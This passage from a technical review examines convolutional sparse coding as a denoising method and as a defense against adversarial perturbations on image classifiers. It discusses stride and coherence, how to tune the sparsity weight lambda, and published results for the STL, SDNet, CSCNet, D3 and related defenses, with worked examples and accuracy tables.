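Simon and Elad add that filters for texture avoid the conflict, which is only partly right. An 8 by 8 filter of vertical stripes also has an inner product of 0.875 with a copy of itself moved down by one pixel. Fewer of its shifted copies match it closely than for a constant filter, because sideways shifts misalign the stripes, but the formula considers only the pair with the largest inner product. Experiments are needed to determine whether coherence does any harm.

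### The denoising experiment

Simon and Elad added Gaussian noise to Set12, a standard set of twelve grayscale test images, and tried to remove the noise with a fixed dictionary of 11-by-11-pixel wave patterns. The dictionary had about twice as many patterns as each pattern had pixels. For each noisy image, they looked for the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that reconstructed the image to within a set distance. They then refitted the code's nonzero entries without minimizing this sum, because minimizing it shrinks them.

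They varied the stride, the spacing between allowed filter positions. Standard CSC has a stride of 1. With a stride of $q$, they coded the image once for each of the $q^2$ ways to place the grid of allowed positions, and averaged the reconstructions. For comparison, they coded all overlapping patches separately and averaged their reconstructions. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels, with noise levels on the 0–255 scale.

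| Noise level | CSC, stride 1 | Stride 4 | Stride 8 | Stride 10 | Patch averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.99 | 30.66 | 31.39 | 31.46 | 31.23 |
| 25 | 25.78 | 27.72 | 28.75 | 28.88 | 28.73 |
| 50 | 21.49 | 23.83 | 25.29 | 25.56 | 25.32 |
| 75 | 18.83 | 21.81 | 23.25 | 23.66 | 23.28 |

PSNR on this scale is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error. At noise level 25, standard CSC thus reduces the error from 25 to about 13, while patch averaging and CSC with a stride of 10 both reduce it to a little over 9. Standard CSC trails patch averaging by more as the noise grows, from 2.2 decibels at level 15 to 4.5 at level 75.

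Simon and Elad attribute the poor result at stride 1 to coherence, which they think lets the code fit the noise as well as the image. Increasing the stride from 1 to 10 does reduce coherence. For a constant filter of 11 by 11 pixels, the inner product with the nearest copy falls from 0.91 to 0.09. But it also reduces the number of dictionary elements per pixel from about 242, many of which will match some of the noise by accident, to 2.4, and raises the number of reconstructions averaged from 1 to 100. The experiment does not separate these three effects.

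The noise was also stronger than a typical attack. On this scale, perturbations of relative size 0.04 and 0.08 to the CIFAR-10 image in the first section have root-mean-square values of about 5 and 10, both below the weakest noise in the table.

### Why averaging many codes helps

Simon and Elad explain the benefit of averaging in Bayesian terms. In the statistical interpretation of the CSC objective, the solver returns the single most probable code. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a different one, the average of all possible codes weighted by their probabilities. If $S$ stands for a choice of which entries are active and $y$ for the noisy image, that average is

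$$\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]=\sum_S P(S\mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid y,S].$$

Suppose that one code has probability 0.6 and gives a pixel the value 0, while another has probability 0.4 and gives it the value 1. Using the value from the more probable code gives an expected squared error of 0.4. Using the probability-weighted average of the two values, 0.4, gives an expected squared error of $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$.

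The sum over $S$ has far too many terms to compute, so a practical method has to sample a few. Patch averaging is one way to do this. If the 11 by 11 filters may go only on a grid with a spacing of 11 pixels, their tiles do not overlap, and the program can code each tile separately. The resulting image looks blocky. The grid has 121 possible starting points, and patch averaging computes the average of the 121 blocky images. Simon and Elad weight these images equally, although the weights in the formula depend on the image. With a stride of 10, neighboring tiles overlap by one pixel and have to agree there, which may explain the small further gain.

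PSNR measures squared error, so it favors averaged estimates, which may not be better for a classifier. The average of many sparse codes is also dense. Averaging might still be useful for a defense. Each code keeps the part of a small perturbation that lies in its active subspace, by the formula in the previous section, so a perturbation would survive the averaging in full only if it lay in the active subspace of every code. This is an inference, since Simon and Elad tested only random noise.

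### Networks that learn to denoise with sparse codes

Simon and Elad then built a neural network, CSCNet, from 12 steps of ISTA. They trained its filters and thresholds to turn noisy images into clean ones. It has 175 filters of 11 by 11 pixels with a stride of 8, and it averages the results for all 64 shifts. On BSD68, a set of 68 test photographs, it reached 29.11 decibels at noise level 25. DnCNN, a widely used denoising network, reached 29.22 with 556,032 parameters, almost nine times CSCNet's 63,700. At noise level 75, CSCNet scored slightly higher, with 24.77 against 24.64.

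Training also made the stride much less important. At noise level 25, a version of CSCNet with a stride of 1 reached 28.74 decibels, only 0.37 below the best stride, whereas the difference had been about 3 decibels with the fixed dictionary. The stride-1 version also beat BM3D, a classic method without a neural network, which reached 28.57. Much of the failure of standard CSC in the fixed-dictionary experiment therefore seems to come from the dictionary and how the code was computed, rather than from placing filters at every pixel.

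A later network, *CDLNet* (Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang, 2021), strengthens this reading. It also unrolls ISTA, but gives every step its own filters. On Kodak, another set of test photographs, the small version of CDLNet did best at stride 1, with 30.19 decibels, and fell to 29.21 at stride 6. On BSD68 it matched CSCNet with about the same number of parameters and no averaging over shifts, and it took 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 143 for CSCNet. Newer general-purpose networks do better still. *Learning of Patch-Based Smooth-Plus-Sparse Models for Image Reconstruction* (Ducotterd, Neumayer and Unser, 2024) reports 29.48 decibels for DRUNet, which has about 32 million parameters.

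| Method | Parameters | PSNR on BSD68, noise level 25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM3D | – | 28.57 |
| CSCNet | 63,700 | 29.11 |
| CDLNet, small | 64,000 | 29.11 |
| DnCNN | 556,032 | 29.22 |
| CDLNet, large | 507,000 | 29.26 |
| DRUNet | 32 million | 29.48 |

CSCNet and CDLNet are trained on pairs of noisy and clean images and do not minimize the CSC objective, so their results do not show that ordinary CSC fits photographs equally well. The STL does minimize that objective, so its method is closer to the fixed-dictionary experiment, although its filters are learned.

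Janjušević and colleagues also found that thresholds need to match the strength of the noise. They trained two versions of CDLNet on noise levels from 1 to 20, one with fixed thresholds and one with thresholds that rise with the noise level. At level 50, the adaptive version reached 26.09 decibels and the fixed one only 16.09, compared with about 14 for the noisy image itself. The STL uses the same $\lambda$ for all inputs, whatever the size of the perturbation.

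### Coding only the texture

CSC works well in several imaging tasks. Simon and Elad noticed that in all of these tasks the images are practically free of noise, and CSC describes only the texture, after another method has removed the smooth part. Programs that enlarge photographs, for example, interpolate the smooth part and use CSC for the remaining detail. Programs that fuse several pictures of one scene split each picture into a smooth and a detailed layer, and merge the sparse codes of the detailed layers.

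The practice is still common. Kofler, Kolbitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Spatially Adaptive $\ell_1$-Norms Weights for Convolutional Synthesis Regularization*, write that most uses of sparse coding need such a step to perform well. For an image $x_0$, they compute the smooth part as

$$x_{\text{low}}=\arg\min_x\;\frac12\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\nabla x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\nabla x$ contains the differences between neighboring pixels and $\beta$ sets the amount of smoothing. They code only $x_{\text{high}}=x_0-x_{\text{low}}$ and add $x_{\text{low}}$ back at the end. With $\beta=5$, for instance, the smooth part keeps all of a constant brightness, 84% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, and 5% of a pattern that alternates from one column to the next. Kofler and colleagues tested their method on brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging, so their results do not measure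 the fit to photographs.

Ducotterd and colleagues trained a model to learn the split, coding patches with 200 penalized atoms and 120 unpenalized ones that are mostly smooth. In denoising BSD68 images at noise level 25, it reached 28.68 decibels, slightly above the 28.60 they measured for BM3D. They chose patches partly because a convolutional dictionary has more degrees of freedom, which they suspect is a disadvantage in difficult reconstruction problems.

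Sun and colleagues do not mention removing the smooth part of an image before coding it. If the STL codes the smooth part too, smooth filters are probably active over much of a typical photograph. Rebuilding the image would then largely preserve a smooth perturbation in those areas, as in the earlier example of the uniform filter. These points about the STL are inferences, because none of the experiments above involved an attack.

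Splitting off the smooth part would probably make the rebuilt pictures more faithful, but it could weaken the defense. The smooth part would bypass the sparse code, along with most of any slowly varying perturbation. This might change little in bright areas, where smooth filters are active anyway. In dark areas, where few filters are active, the split would preserve a perturbation that thresholding might otherwise have removed. A defender using the split would therefore need another way to clean the smooth part.

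### Checks to run on a trained dictionary

Anyone who trains a dictionary can measure how well it fits natural images before testing any attack. The test images should be clean and held out from training, and the solver should run to convergence, since stopping it early can make the fit look worse than it is.

**Reconstruction PSNR** is the PSNR between $x$ and $T(x)$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.032. At that quality, rebuilding changes a clean image about as much as an attack that shifts every value by 0.031. Measuring smooth and textured areas separately helps, because a good average can hide that fine texture was lost. Kofler and colleagues similarly leave the empty background out of their scores. They also report structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

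A high PSNR means little without a count of the nonzero entries. The count per neighborhood shows where the code is dense, and the count per filter shows which filters are used most. In the photograph that Rey-Otero and colleagues coded, the constant filter dominated. They warn that this also keeps a learning algorithm from improving the other filters, and they propose limiting the error in each patch instead of the total error. When filling in missing pixels with filters learned from the damaged image, a version of this method beat an earlier CSC method on six of seven photographs. Its average gain over all seven was 0.43 decibels.

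A **residual image** shows $x-T(x)$, magnified if necessary; Kofler and colleagues multiply theirs by 3. If the dictionary fits well, the residual looks like faint, structureless noise. Visible outlines of objects mean that the code has lost real detail, either because $\lambda$ is too large or because the dictionary lacks a suitable filter. In the brain scans, methods with a single $\lambda$ for the whole image left larger errors at boundaries than methods that adapted $\lambda$ across the image.

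One way to check the fit is to add random noise of the same length as the expected attack and measure how much of it survives in $T$. A dictionary that rebuilds the noise as faithfully as the photograph has not captured what distinguishes the two. Removing all the noise is not a realistic goal. In tests by Ducotterd and colleagues, DRUNet reached 38.09 decibels on BSD68 at noise level 5, roughly the strength of an attack of relative size 0.04. The remaining error was about 3.2, so even this network reduced the error by only a little over a third.

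## Choosing how much detail to give up

A defense can remove more of a perturbation if it also discards more of the picture. In the STL, the sparsity weight $\lambda$, the number of filters and their size control this trade-off. Sun and colleagues varied all three, and later researchers have tried to set $\lambda$ automatically.

### Why detail and perturbation disappear together

Sparse coding treats a faint detail and an equally faint perturbation of the same shape the same way, because the code does not record whether a pattern came from the scene or an attacker.

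Two neighboring samples of height $h$, with zeros around them, have an inner product of $\sqrt2\,h$ with the earlier filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Rebuilding lowers their height by $\lambda/\sqrt2$, and they vanish once $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt2\,h$. The table shows the remaining height of a strong edge, a faint detail in the scene, and an attacker's perturbation added either in an empty part of the signal or on top of the edge.

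| $\lambda$ | Edge, height 3 | Faint detail, height 0.3 | Perturbation in an empty part, height 0.1 | Perturbation on the edge, height 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.965 | 0.265 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.929 | 0.229 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.859 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.646 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For $\lambda$ between 0.141 and 0.424, the perturbation in the empty part is gone and some of the faint detail remains. If the detail also had a height of 0.1, no $\lambda$ could remove that perturbation and keep the detail. The perturbation on the edge remains at every value in the table, so trying to remove it by raising $\lambda$ only loses more detail.

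*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) describes the same compromise for a simpler defense, which keeps only a small fraction of an image's coefficients. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s was 98.2% accurate, but without the defense, an attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The defense brought accuracy back close to its original level and worked best when it kept 2% of the coefficients.

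The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on how bright the image is. If $T_\lambda$ stands for rebuilding with weight $\lambda$, then for any positive number $c$

$$T_\lambda(cx)=c\,T_{\lambda/c}(x).$$

A photograph at half brightness loses the same share of its detail at $\lambda=0.2$ as the original does at $\lambda=0.4$. If the perturbation's L2 norm is limited to a fixed fraction of the image's, halving the brightness also halves the largest permitted perturbation, so a defender could make $\lambda$ proportional to the image's L2 norm. Sun and colleagues use one value of $\lambda$ for all images.

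Random noise gives a rough idea of how large $\lambda$ has to be. If the noise has a root-mean-square value of $\sigma$, its inner product with a filter of length 1 is typically about $\sigma$, and the largest of $M$ inner products is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. With 64 filters, an image of 64 by 64 pixels has $M=262{,}144$ code entries. A perturbation of relative size 0.08, on a photograph with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, has $\sigma=0.04$, so the largest inner product is about $0.04\times5.0=0.20$. Sun and colleagues give no reason for their default $\lambda$ of 0.2, but by this estimate it is just enough to keep random noise of that strength out of plain areas where no filter is active. A perturbation that lines up with the filters produces much larger inner products.

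### Varying λ in the STL

Sun and colleagues increased $\lambda$ to about 0.5 on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet-10 images, with FGSM perturbations of relative size 0.08. They used an uninformed attack and a VGG-16 classifier trained on ordinary photographs. As $\lambda$ rose, the rebuilt images became blurrier and accuracy on clean images fell, but the gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrank.

Other results in the paper give two points on these curves. At $\lambda=0$ the STL changes nothing, so the accuracies are those without a defense, 86.7% on clean images and 28.2% on attacked ones. At $\lambda=0.2$, with a single dictionary, they are 79.3% and 54.7%. This narrows the gap from 58 points to 25 but lowers accuracy on clean images by 7 points.

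A small gap between clean and attacked accuracy is not a good goal, because both can be low. If $\lambda$ is so large that every picture comes out blank, the gap is zero and both accuracies are about 10%, the result of guessing among ten equally common classes. As $\lambda$ grows, attacked accuracy must therefore rise at first and eventually fall. The useful values of $\lambda$ are those up to and including the one where attacked accuracy peaks, since raising $\lambda$ further lowers both accuracies.

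Which $\lambda$ is best below the peak depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs are attacked, overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a_0+p\,a_{\text{adv}},$$

where $a_0$ is the clean accuracy and $a_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked accuracy. With the figures above, using the STL at $\lambda=0.2$ pays only if more than 22% of inputs are attacked. Retraining the classifier on rebuilt images changes this a great deal. It raises the two accuracies at $\lambda=0.2$ to 84.4% and 72.8%, and the break-even point drops to 5%. Both percentages assume an uninformed attacker and count all errors as equally serious.

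The sweep's results also apply less directly to the full defense, which retrains the classifier. Part of the loss on clean images comes from showing blurred pictures to a classifier that has only seen sharp ones. Retraining recovers some of that loss, so the best $\lambda$ for a retrained classifier may be larger than the best value in the sweep. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they learned new filters for each $\lambda$ or only recomputed the codes.

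### Plotting picture quality against accuracy

Sun and colleagues compared the STL with other ways of cleaning an image by plotting picture quality and accuracy. They measured picture quality as the PSNR between the rebuilt attacked image $T(x+\eta)$ and the clean original $x$. Each method's accuracy is shown as an interval from its accuracy on attacked images to its accuracy on clean ones. A good method has a high PSNR and a short interval at high accuracy. Sun and colleagues report that the STL has both the highest PSNR and the best interval.

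The accuracy axis runs from 50% to 85%, which fits the results for retrained classifiers, since some methods fall to about 34% under attack when the classifier is unchanged. If the figure shows those results, the STL's interval runs from 72.8% under attack to 84.4% on clean images with a single dictionary, and from 75.1% to 84.2% with clusters. The interval for image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from pieces of clean ones, runs from 73.0% to 77.4%. Quilting has the shorter interval, and its attacked accuracy is slightly above that of the single-dictionary STL. The STL's advantage over quilting is mostly in clean accuracy.

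The PSNR axis is harder to interpret, because a method that does nothing would also score well. The values run from 23 to 28 decibels, which correspond to root-mean-square errors from 0.071 down to 0.040. A perturbation of relative size 0.08 on a photograph with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 is an error of 0.040, so the attacked image scores 28 decibels before any defense is applied. By this measure, the methods leave the picture about as far from the original as the attacker did, or farther, but they replace the attacker's error with one that harms the classifier less. A high PSNR is therefore a good sign only if the attacked accuracy is also high.

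### How many filters, and how large

To test the number and size of filters, Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and used classifiers retrained on rebuilt images. More filters raised accuracy on clean images and lowered it on attacked ones, though they do not name the attack. They attribute this to extra filters tending to learn high-frequency patterns, which can help rebuild any patch, including a perturbed one. The plot's accuracy axis runs from 60% to 100%, so attacked accuracy probably stayed above 60% over the whole range.

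Related methods show a similar but less regular pattern. Steunou and colleagues found that keeping more principal components raised clean accuracy but exposed the classifier to more features that an attacker could exploit. Using sparse components instead of ordinary ones improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, so the kind of dictionary matters as well as its size. D3, an earlier defense that replaces each patch with a sparse combination of natural patches, uses dictionaries of 10,000 to 40,000 patches. In the ImageNet results that Sun and colleagues list for D3, the larger dictionary raised clean accuracy from 70.8% to 71.8%. It lowered accuracy under DeepFool from 64.6% to 63.1%, but slightly raised accuracy under FGSM, from 68.3% to 68.6%.

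Adding filters makes both the scene and the perturbation easier to fit, and raising $\lambda$ partly offsets this. Sun and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their sweeps do not show whether 128 filters with a larger $\lambda$ would do better than 64 filters with $\lambda=0.2$.

Filter size had little effect on accuracy. The filters shown range from 4 to 32 pixels wide. This result is expected for a perturbation with random signs, because its typical inner product with a unit-norm filter does not depend on the filter's size. For smooth perturbations, size should matter. In the earlier example of a plain area raised by 0.031, the inner product with a uniform filter is 0.21 at a width of 4 pixels, 0.43 at 8 and 0.86 at 16. With $\lambda=0.2$, the 4-pixel filter removes almost all of the change, while the 16-pixel filter keeps most of it. A defender who expects smooth attacks should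 test filter size again.

### SDNet, a classifier with a sparse coding layer

*Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) put CSC inside the classifier and made $\lambda$ adjustable after training. Its network, SDNet, is an ordinary ResNet with a CSC layer in place of the first convolutional layer. The CSC layer computes a sparse code of the image and passes that code to the next layer, whereas the STL passes on a rebuilt image. Training uses the class labels to adjust the filters together with the rest of the network, and keeps every filter at length 1.

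The CSC layer runs only two steps of FISTA, with $\lambda=0.1$. On CIFAR-10 test images, 52% of its code entries are zero. The 18-layer SDNet reached 95.20% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.47% on ImageNet, compared with 95.54% and 68.98% for the ordinary ResNet-18. SDNet trained almost as fast as ResNet-18, processing 1,500 CIFAR-10 images per second against 1,600. When the CSC layer was replaced with one that coded overlapping patches, the speed fell to 158 images per second.

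Dai and colleagues started from the stability theorem of Papyan and colleagues, in which the right $\lambda$ is proportional to the size of the perturbation. They trained the network once on clean images and raised $\lambda$ when the test images were noisy. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with standard corruptions at five levels of severity. As they increased $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.5, accuracy on noisy images rose and then fell, and the peak moved to larger $\lambda$ as the noise got stronger. Changing $\lambda$ did not help against the three mildest levels of impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

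In practice, a user does not know how strong the noise is. Dai and colleagues estimate it from the residual:

1. Add noise of one type to the training images at several strengths.
2. For each strength, measure the average residual at $\lambda=0.1$ and find the $\lambda$ that gives the best accuracy.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the best $\lambda$ from the residual.
4. Measure the average residual of the noisy test images at $\lambda=0.1$, and read $\lambda$ off the line.

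The table shows the results for Gaussian noise.

| Severity | ResNet-18 | SDNet, $\lambda=0.1$ | SDNet, $\lambda$ from the line | $\lambda$ from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.43% | 81.78% | 84.76% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 56.17% | 63.50% | 74.87% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 34.86% | 43.86% | 61.38% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 28.23% | 35.84% | 54.77% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 23.45% | 27.92% | 48.84% | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement at the higher noise levels comes from changing $\lambda$, not from the CSC layer itself. The method requires knowing the type of noise, because each type has a different line. It also works less well for some types, adding an average of 14 points over the five levels for Gaussian noise but only 3 for impulse noise. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy from 25.0% to 29.2%, and using eight FISTA steps instead of two raised it to 30.9%.

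These values of $\lambda$ do not apply to the STL, because SDNet learns its filters for classification, stops the solver after two steps and never reconstructs the image. But the STL also needs a larger $\lambda$ when the noise is stronger, as does any form of sparse coding.

Dai and colleagues also tested SDNet against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. In the next table, the first row of results is for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the second is for attacks with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm.

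| Limit on the perturbation | ResNet-18 | SDNet, $\lambda=0.1$ | SDNet, $\lambda$ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 35.18% |
| L2, 0.5 | 29.47% | 29.95% | 62.80% |

At $\lambda=0.1$, the CSC layer gives practically no protection, so sparse coding alone does not make this network robust. According to the paper, Dai and colleagues computed the perturbations on SDNet with $\lambda=0.1$ and then changed $\lambda$. The large gains in the last column therefore measure only how well an attack computed for one setting transfers to another. An attacker who knows the new $\lambda$ can compute a new attack, and accuracy could then fall well below 35%. The paper also doesn't report the tuned values of $\lambda$ or the clean accuracy at those values, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy was lost by tuning.

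Estimating $\lambda$ from the residual has a further weakness against attackers, because the residual can stay the same length even when a perturbation survives rebuilding. In the six-sample example, the clean signal leaves a residual of length 0.2. The alternating perturbation, which rebuilding removes completely, increases that length to 0.32. The aligned perturbation, which survives in full, leaves it at exactly 0.2.

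### Learning λ during training

Qin, Liu and colleagues extended SDNet in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (September 2026) by learning $\lambda$ together with the filters. They differentiate the FISTA steps with respect to $\lambda$ to find how a small change in $\lambda$ would affect the loss. To favor sparser codes, they add 0.001 times the average absolute code entry to the usual classification loss.

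Qin and colleagues built one network with a single CSC layer and another with CSC layers in place of all the convolutional layers. Each layer in the second network has its own $\lambda$, which stays small early in training, rises quickly once training accuracy levels off, and tends to be larger in later layers. The network thus appears to keep most of an image's detail in its early layers and discard more in later ones. It reached 97.65% on clean CIFAR-10 images but trained at less than a third the speed of an ordinary ResNet-18.

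After training, the method re-estimates $\lambda$ from about 100 corrupted images without labels. For one layer, it minimizes

$$\log R-\log\frac{q}{1+q},$$

where $q$ is the new $\lambda$ divided by the trained one, and $R$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by a reference value. Doubling $\lambda$ from its trained value raises $q/(1+q)$ from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac23$, so it lowers this loss only if the squared error grows by less than a third. Doubling it again pays only if the error grows by less than a fifth. In a noisy image, much of the error is noise that the code leaves out anyway. A larger $\lambda$ then adds proportionally less error, and the minimum moves to a larger $\lambda$. The adapted values did rise with the severity of the noise.

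On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, adaptation raised average accuracy from 51.62% to 66.79% for the network with one CSC layer and from 53.98% to 68.34% for the one with CSC layers throughout. Using 500 images instead of 100 added less than one percentage point for the one-layer network. Impulse noise was again the hardest type, with a gain of about 5 percentage points for either network.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from $\lambda$. The networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using averages collected during training, and Qin and colleagues write that the adaptation can also update these averages. In their comparison, updating the averages alone raised SDNet from 50.58% to 64.91%, and adapting $\lambda$ raised it to 65.26%. If the second figure includes the new averages, $\lambda$ contributed about a third of a point. But Dai and colleagues' straight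 line had reached 64.92% on the same test by changing $\lambda$, so the two adjustments may largely correct the same problem.

Qin and colleagues report tests on random corruptions but not on adversarial perturbations. Both their method and that of Dai and colleagues set one $\lambda$ for a whole set of images with similar corruption. An attacker may submit a single perturbed image among many clean ones, which would hardly change the average over the set. An attacker who supplies many of the 100 images might be able to push $\lambda$ toward a harmful value.

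### A tuning procedure

The following procedure for the STL combines these results with the previous section's checks on a trained dictionary. No published work has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Set aside clean validation images, and fix the pixel scale, the solver and its stopping rule.
2. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can afford to lose.
3. Estimate a starting value from $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, with $\sigma$ set by the largest perturbation the defense should handle. Try values from a quarter of this to four times as much, doubling each time. For a starting value of 0.2, these are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.
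4. For each $\lambda$, rebuild the training images and retrain the classifier on them. If this takes too long, use the original classifier to rule out the worst values and retrain only for the rest.
5. Measure clean and attacked accuracy on the validation images. Compute the attack anew for each setting, with full knowledge of the defense, because an old attack may fail merely because the setting has changed.
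6. Among the values that meet the limit on clean accuracy, choose the one with the highest attacked accuracy. Ignore small differences. With 2,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 points.
7. Learn the filters again at the chosen $\lambda$. Then try half and twice as many filters, and adjust $\lambda$ each time.
8. Measure the final setting once, on test images that played no part in the choice.

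Some signs of a poor choice are visible before the full set of attacks has run.

| Measurement | $\lambda$ is too small | $\lambda$ is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy | Rises when $\lambda$ increases | Falls when $\lambda$ increases |
| Clean accuracy | Almost the same as without the defense | Well below that level, even after retraining |
| Nonzero code entries | About as many as pixel values, or more | None in areas with visible texture |
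| Residual image | Almost blank | Contains outlines of objects |
| Random noise as strong as the attack | Mostly survives rebuilding | Disappears together with fine texture |

Both kinds of sign can appear at the same $\lambda$, for example when the rebuilt pictures have lost their texture but the attack still succeeds. Changing $\lambda$ will not solve that problem, because the perturbation probably lies in patterns that the code also uses to represent the scene, like the perturbation on the edge in the first table. The defender has to change the filters or add another kind of defense.

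## Testing with attacks that ignore the defense

A defender can put the STL in front of an existing classifier and, optionally, retrain the classifier on rebuilt versions of its clean training images. Without retraining, the defender needs only the filters, and Sun and colleagues suggest this option for users who lack the training data. Retraining requires running the solver on every training image, about 1.2 million for ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of the clustered STL in front of VGG-16.

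| Test images | No defense | STL, classifier unchanged | STL, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 at 64 pixels, clean | 86.7% | 80.2% | 84.2% |
| The same, FGSM 0.08 | 28.2% | 57.3% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-10 at 128 pixels, clean | 89.9% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| The same, FGSM 0.08 | 21.2% | 47.3% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.0% | 83.6% | 90.1% |
| The same, FGSM 0.08 | 58.2% | 71.0% | 85.7% |

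Retraining must do more than get the classifier used to blurred pictures, because at 128 pixels it raised accuracy under attack by 27 points without raising clean accuracy. The retrained network may rely less on fine detail, where much of the remaining perturbation lies. Its weights have also changed, so a perturbation computed on the old weights may be less effective against the new ones.

### What the attacker knew

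In the tests with an unchanged classifier, Sun and colleagues computed the perturbations on that classifier. The attacker knew its architecture and weights but ignored the STL. For the retrained classifier, they refer to "unknown black-box attacks" but don't state which model's gradients the attacker used. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the accuracies without a defense are identical in both sets of tests, so both sets probably used the same attacked images, computed on the unchanged classifier. If so, the attacker used neither the filters nor the retrained weights.

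The ImageNet test follows the protocol of *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on networks trained on transformed ones. In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained weights but still ignored the transformation. Accuracy with image quilting fell from 64.1% to 30.5% under CW, and from 65.2% to 34.5% under DeepFool. About half of quilting's apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not having the retrained weights. Sun and colleagues report no such test for the STL.

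### The other defenses

Sun and colleagues compared the STL with several other ways of cleaning an image:

- Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, pass the image through an autoencoder trained on clean pictures, which moves it closer to them. A separate detector rejects images that look too unlike the training data.
- Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use a generative network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Their program goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed range.
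- Total-variation minimization, in Guo and colleagues' version, picks about half the pixels at random and builds a smooth image that roughly agrees with them.
- Quilting replaces each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with a similar one from a store of a million clean patches. Guo and colleagues' crop ensemble combines quilting with total-variation minimization and averages the classifier's predictions over random crops.
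- Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, replace some pixels with randomly chosen neighbors, mostly away from the main object. They then apply a soft threshold to the image's wavelet coefficients.

For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier for each method, although MagNet, PixelDefend and pixel deflection were designed for unmodified classifiers.

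D3 is the closest relative of the STL. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018), in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, cut the image into overlapping patches, rebuild each from four or five stored patches, and average the results where patches overlap. The stored patches all have length 1, and the program chooses them one at a time:

1. Compute the inner product of the image patch with every stored patch.
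2. Choose the stored patch with the largest inner product in absolute value, multiply it by that inner product, and subtract the result from the image patch.
3. Repeat the procedure on the remainder, with a different dictionary at each step.

Each dictionary holds 10,000 or 40,000 patches. The program samples candidate patches mainly from the parts of clean images that most affect the classifier's output. It stores a candidate only if the patches already stored leave more than 85% of its length unexplained. Keeping the stored patches far apart makes it more likely that a clean patch and its attacked version will be matched to the same stored patches.

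A two-pixel patch shows why this matters. Let the patch be $(2,1)$ and the stored patches $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(1,0)$, and suppose the program uses only one of them. The inner products are 2.2 and 2, so it chooses $(0.8,0.6)$ and produces $(1.76,1.32)$. Adding the perturbation $(0.1,-0.1)$ does not change the choice, and the rebuilt patch moves by only 0.02, although the perturbation has length 0.14. Adding $(0.3,-0.3)$ instead makes the inner products 2.26 and 2.3, so the program switches to $(1,0)$ and produces $(2.3,0)$. The rebuilt patch then moves by 1.43, more than three times the perturbation's length of 0.42. The STL can't amplify a perturbation like this if its solver converges, because $T$ never increases the distance between two images.

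D3 still did much better than quilting when the attacker had the retrained weights and ignored the transformation. With 10,000 patches per dictionary and four steps, accuracy under CW was 64.5%, compared with 65.0% when the attacker used a separate network. With 40,000 patches and five steps, it was 57.9%, compared with 63.3%.

### Results on small images

The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with retrained classifiers. The relative size limit is 0.04 for BIM, DeepFool and CW.

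| Attack | No defense | MagNet | PixelDefend | STL with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| FGSM 0.08 | 58.2% | 73.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| FGSM 0.04 | 65.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| BIM | 18.0% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| DeepFool | 17.6% | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CW | 9.4% | 85.9% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Under CW, the STL raises accuracy from 9.4% to 89.0%, about one point below its accuracy on clean images. PixelDefend does almost as well. It scores 0.6 points lower under DeepFool and CW, but this could be due to chance, since the standard error of such a difference is about 0.4 points for 10,000 test images. The STL leads more clearly under BIM and the larger FGSM perturbation, while PixelDefend is slightly ahead under the smaller FGSM perturbation.

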